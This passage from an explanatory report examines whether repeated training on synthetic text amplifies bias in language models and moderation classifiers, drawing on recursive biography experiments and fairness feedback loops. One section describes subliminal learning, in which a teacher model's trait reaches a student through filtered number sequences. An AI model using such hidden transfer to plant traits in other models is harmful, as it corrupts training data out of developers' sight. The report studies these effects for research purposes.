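The first round supports the claim. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four synthetic runs, while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. An extra round of training on human text slightly reduced the gap and lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points. The synthetic text seems to have increased the bias, since extra training on human text did not.

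Results from the later rounds are less clear. In the recursive seeded run, the gap barely changed between rounds 1 and 3, while the MMLU score fell from 41.97 to 35.54. In the recursive few-shot run, the gap peaked in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting level. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses does equally badly on men and women, so the gap may have shrunk because the model got worse, not because it became fairer.

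The fall in MMLU isn't good evidence of model collapse, because most of it also happened without synthetic text. The model scored 34.57 after four extra rounds of training on human-written biographies and 33.82 after four recursive seeded rounds. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies could explain nearly all of the fall.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a near-identical alternative, where 50% means no preference. In the recursive seeded run, this share rose from 57.81% to 61.25% after one round and fell to 55.63% after five, with no steady trend. SOFA rose in every round, but the paper gives no SOFA scores for training on human text alone, so extra training may account for some of the rise.

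The iterative runs are better evidence that bias can grow with little loss of general ability. Both ended with a gap of about 18 or 19 and lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU, though in the seeded iterative run nearly all the increase came in the first round. The team describes the recursive regime as more harmful. That fits the seeded runs, but among the few-shot runs, the iterative one had the higher peak and final gaps.

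The published figures have no margins of error, and over three consecutive rounds the gap in the iterative seeded run fell from 17.40 to 14.15, then rose to 18.34. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise. A few professions also have a large effect on the gap, because the formula squares each difference. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared differences in the recursive seeded run. Without those two professions, the gap would have risen from 13.0 to 15.6. By round 5, the model identified male attorneys correctly 49 percentage points more often than female attorneys, up from 21 points at the start.

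Bias may also level off. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had a small Gemma model expand prompts about occupations for three rounds, without retraining it. One measure of gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting prompts had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The researchers conclude that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias. But a second measure, which counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 for the low-bias prompts, so three rounds are too few to show whether bias levels off. ToxiCraft used a similar loop, feeding GPT-4's best texts back as seeds without retraining the model.

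### Classifiers that label data for their successors

Turning a classifier's scores into yes-or-no labels can amplify bias. In the Wikipedia data, annotators had marked 57.4% of comments containing "gay" as toxic. A classifier that relied on that word alone would score them all at about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label them all toxic, and the toxic share in the next classifier's training data would rise to 100%. If the developer instead assigned labels at random, using each score as the probability of a toxic label, the share would stay near 57%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) reports more generally that how much bias grows depends on how closely a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data.

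Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the previous one. On two datasets of colored digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds, and unfairness between groups increased. They also trained chains of image generators, each on images produced by the previous one. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with gender as the group, the minority group's share of the generated images eventually fell to 0%.

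An even mixture of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also tried balancing each training batch by group and label, which made most of the classifiers fairer. It didn't help on FairFace, a set of faces from seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few faces from six of the groups to balance the batches. The first CelebA generator distorted the data so badly that classifiers trained on its images were close to random from the start, so loops with better generators may deteriorate more slowly.

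Their most useful finding for moderation is that each classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when the researchers scored it against its predecessor's labels. The decline showed only when they scored the classifiers against the original data. Letting a judge model label its own test set hides errors in the same way, but in a chain of models the hidden errors can grow with each round.

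### Traits carried by unrelated data

Filtering generated text may not remove all of the generator's influence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it and tests it further. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favorite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

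*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that in the standard experiment, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proposed that this shared starting point makes the transfer possible. If the two models begin with the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs can also move the student towards the teacher's other traits.

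Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point isn't necessary but makes the effect much stronger with number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did. Among those students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written output, those from the same model had no consistent advantage.

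The effect can also depend on how the student trains and what prompt it receives. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether the effect appears.

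Most moderation classifiers discussed here, such as BERT and DeBERTa, don't share a base model with the generators that wrote their data. Llama 3.1 is an exception, since it wrote about a fifth of PersonaHate's usable texts and was then trained on the finished dataset. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and text from PersonaHate's seven other generators would dilute any signal from one model. The subliminal learning experiments also concern preferences for things such as animals and trees, so it is still a guess that a moderation classifier could pick up bias against an identity group this way.

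### How much applies to moderation

In most moderation projects, a generator writes examples and the developer trains a separate classifier on them, without feeding anything back to the generator. This single use of generated data isn't recursive, so the first round of the biography experiment is a closer comparison than the fifth. Even the first round is a loose comparison, because the same model wrote the biographies and trained on them.

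A real loop would arise if a platform used each version of its classifier to label training data for the next. OpenAI's active learning was similar in that the current model chose texts for the next training set, but people labelled those texts, which added new human judgments in every round.

Occupational gender bias also differs from the tendency to flag identity words. Both can come from an association between a group and a label, and repeated training could strengthen either. But a developer can't use a larger gap between male and female attorneys to estimate how many more harmless posts a classifier would flag.

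No published experiment appears to have retrained a moderation classifier for several rounds on its own labels, or on text from successive generators, and measured false alarms by identity group. The closest study found, *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (2023), covers a single round. A teacher classifier trains on human-labelled posts and labels new ones, a filter removes the new posts labelled with low confidence, and a student classifier trains on the remaining new posts and the human-labelled ones. If the teacher labels harmless posts containing "gay" as hateful with high confidence, those mistakes will pass the filter, and only the human-labelled posts can correct them.
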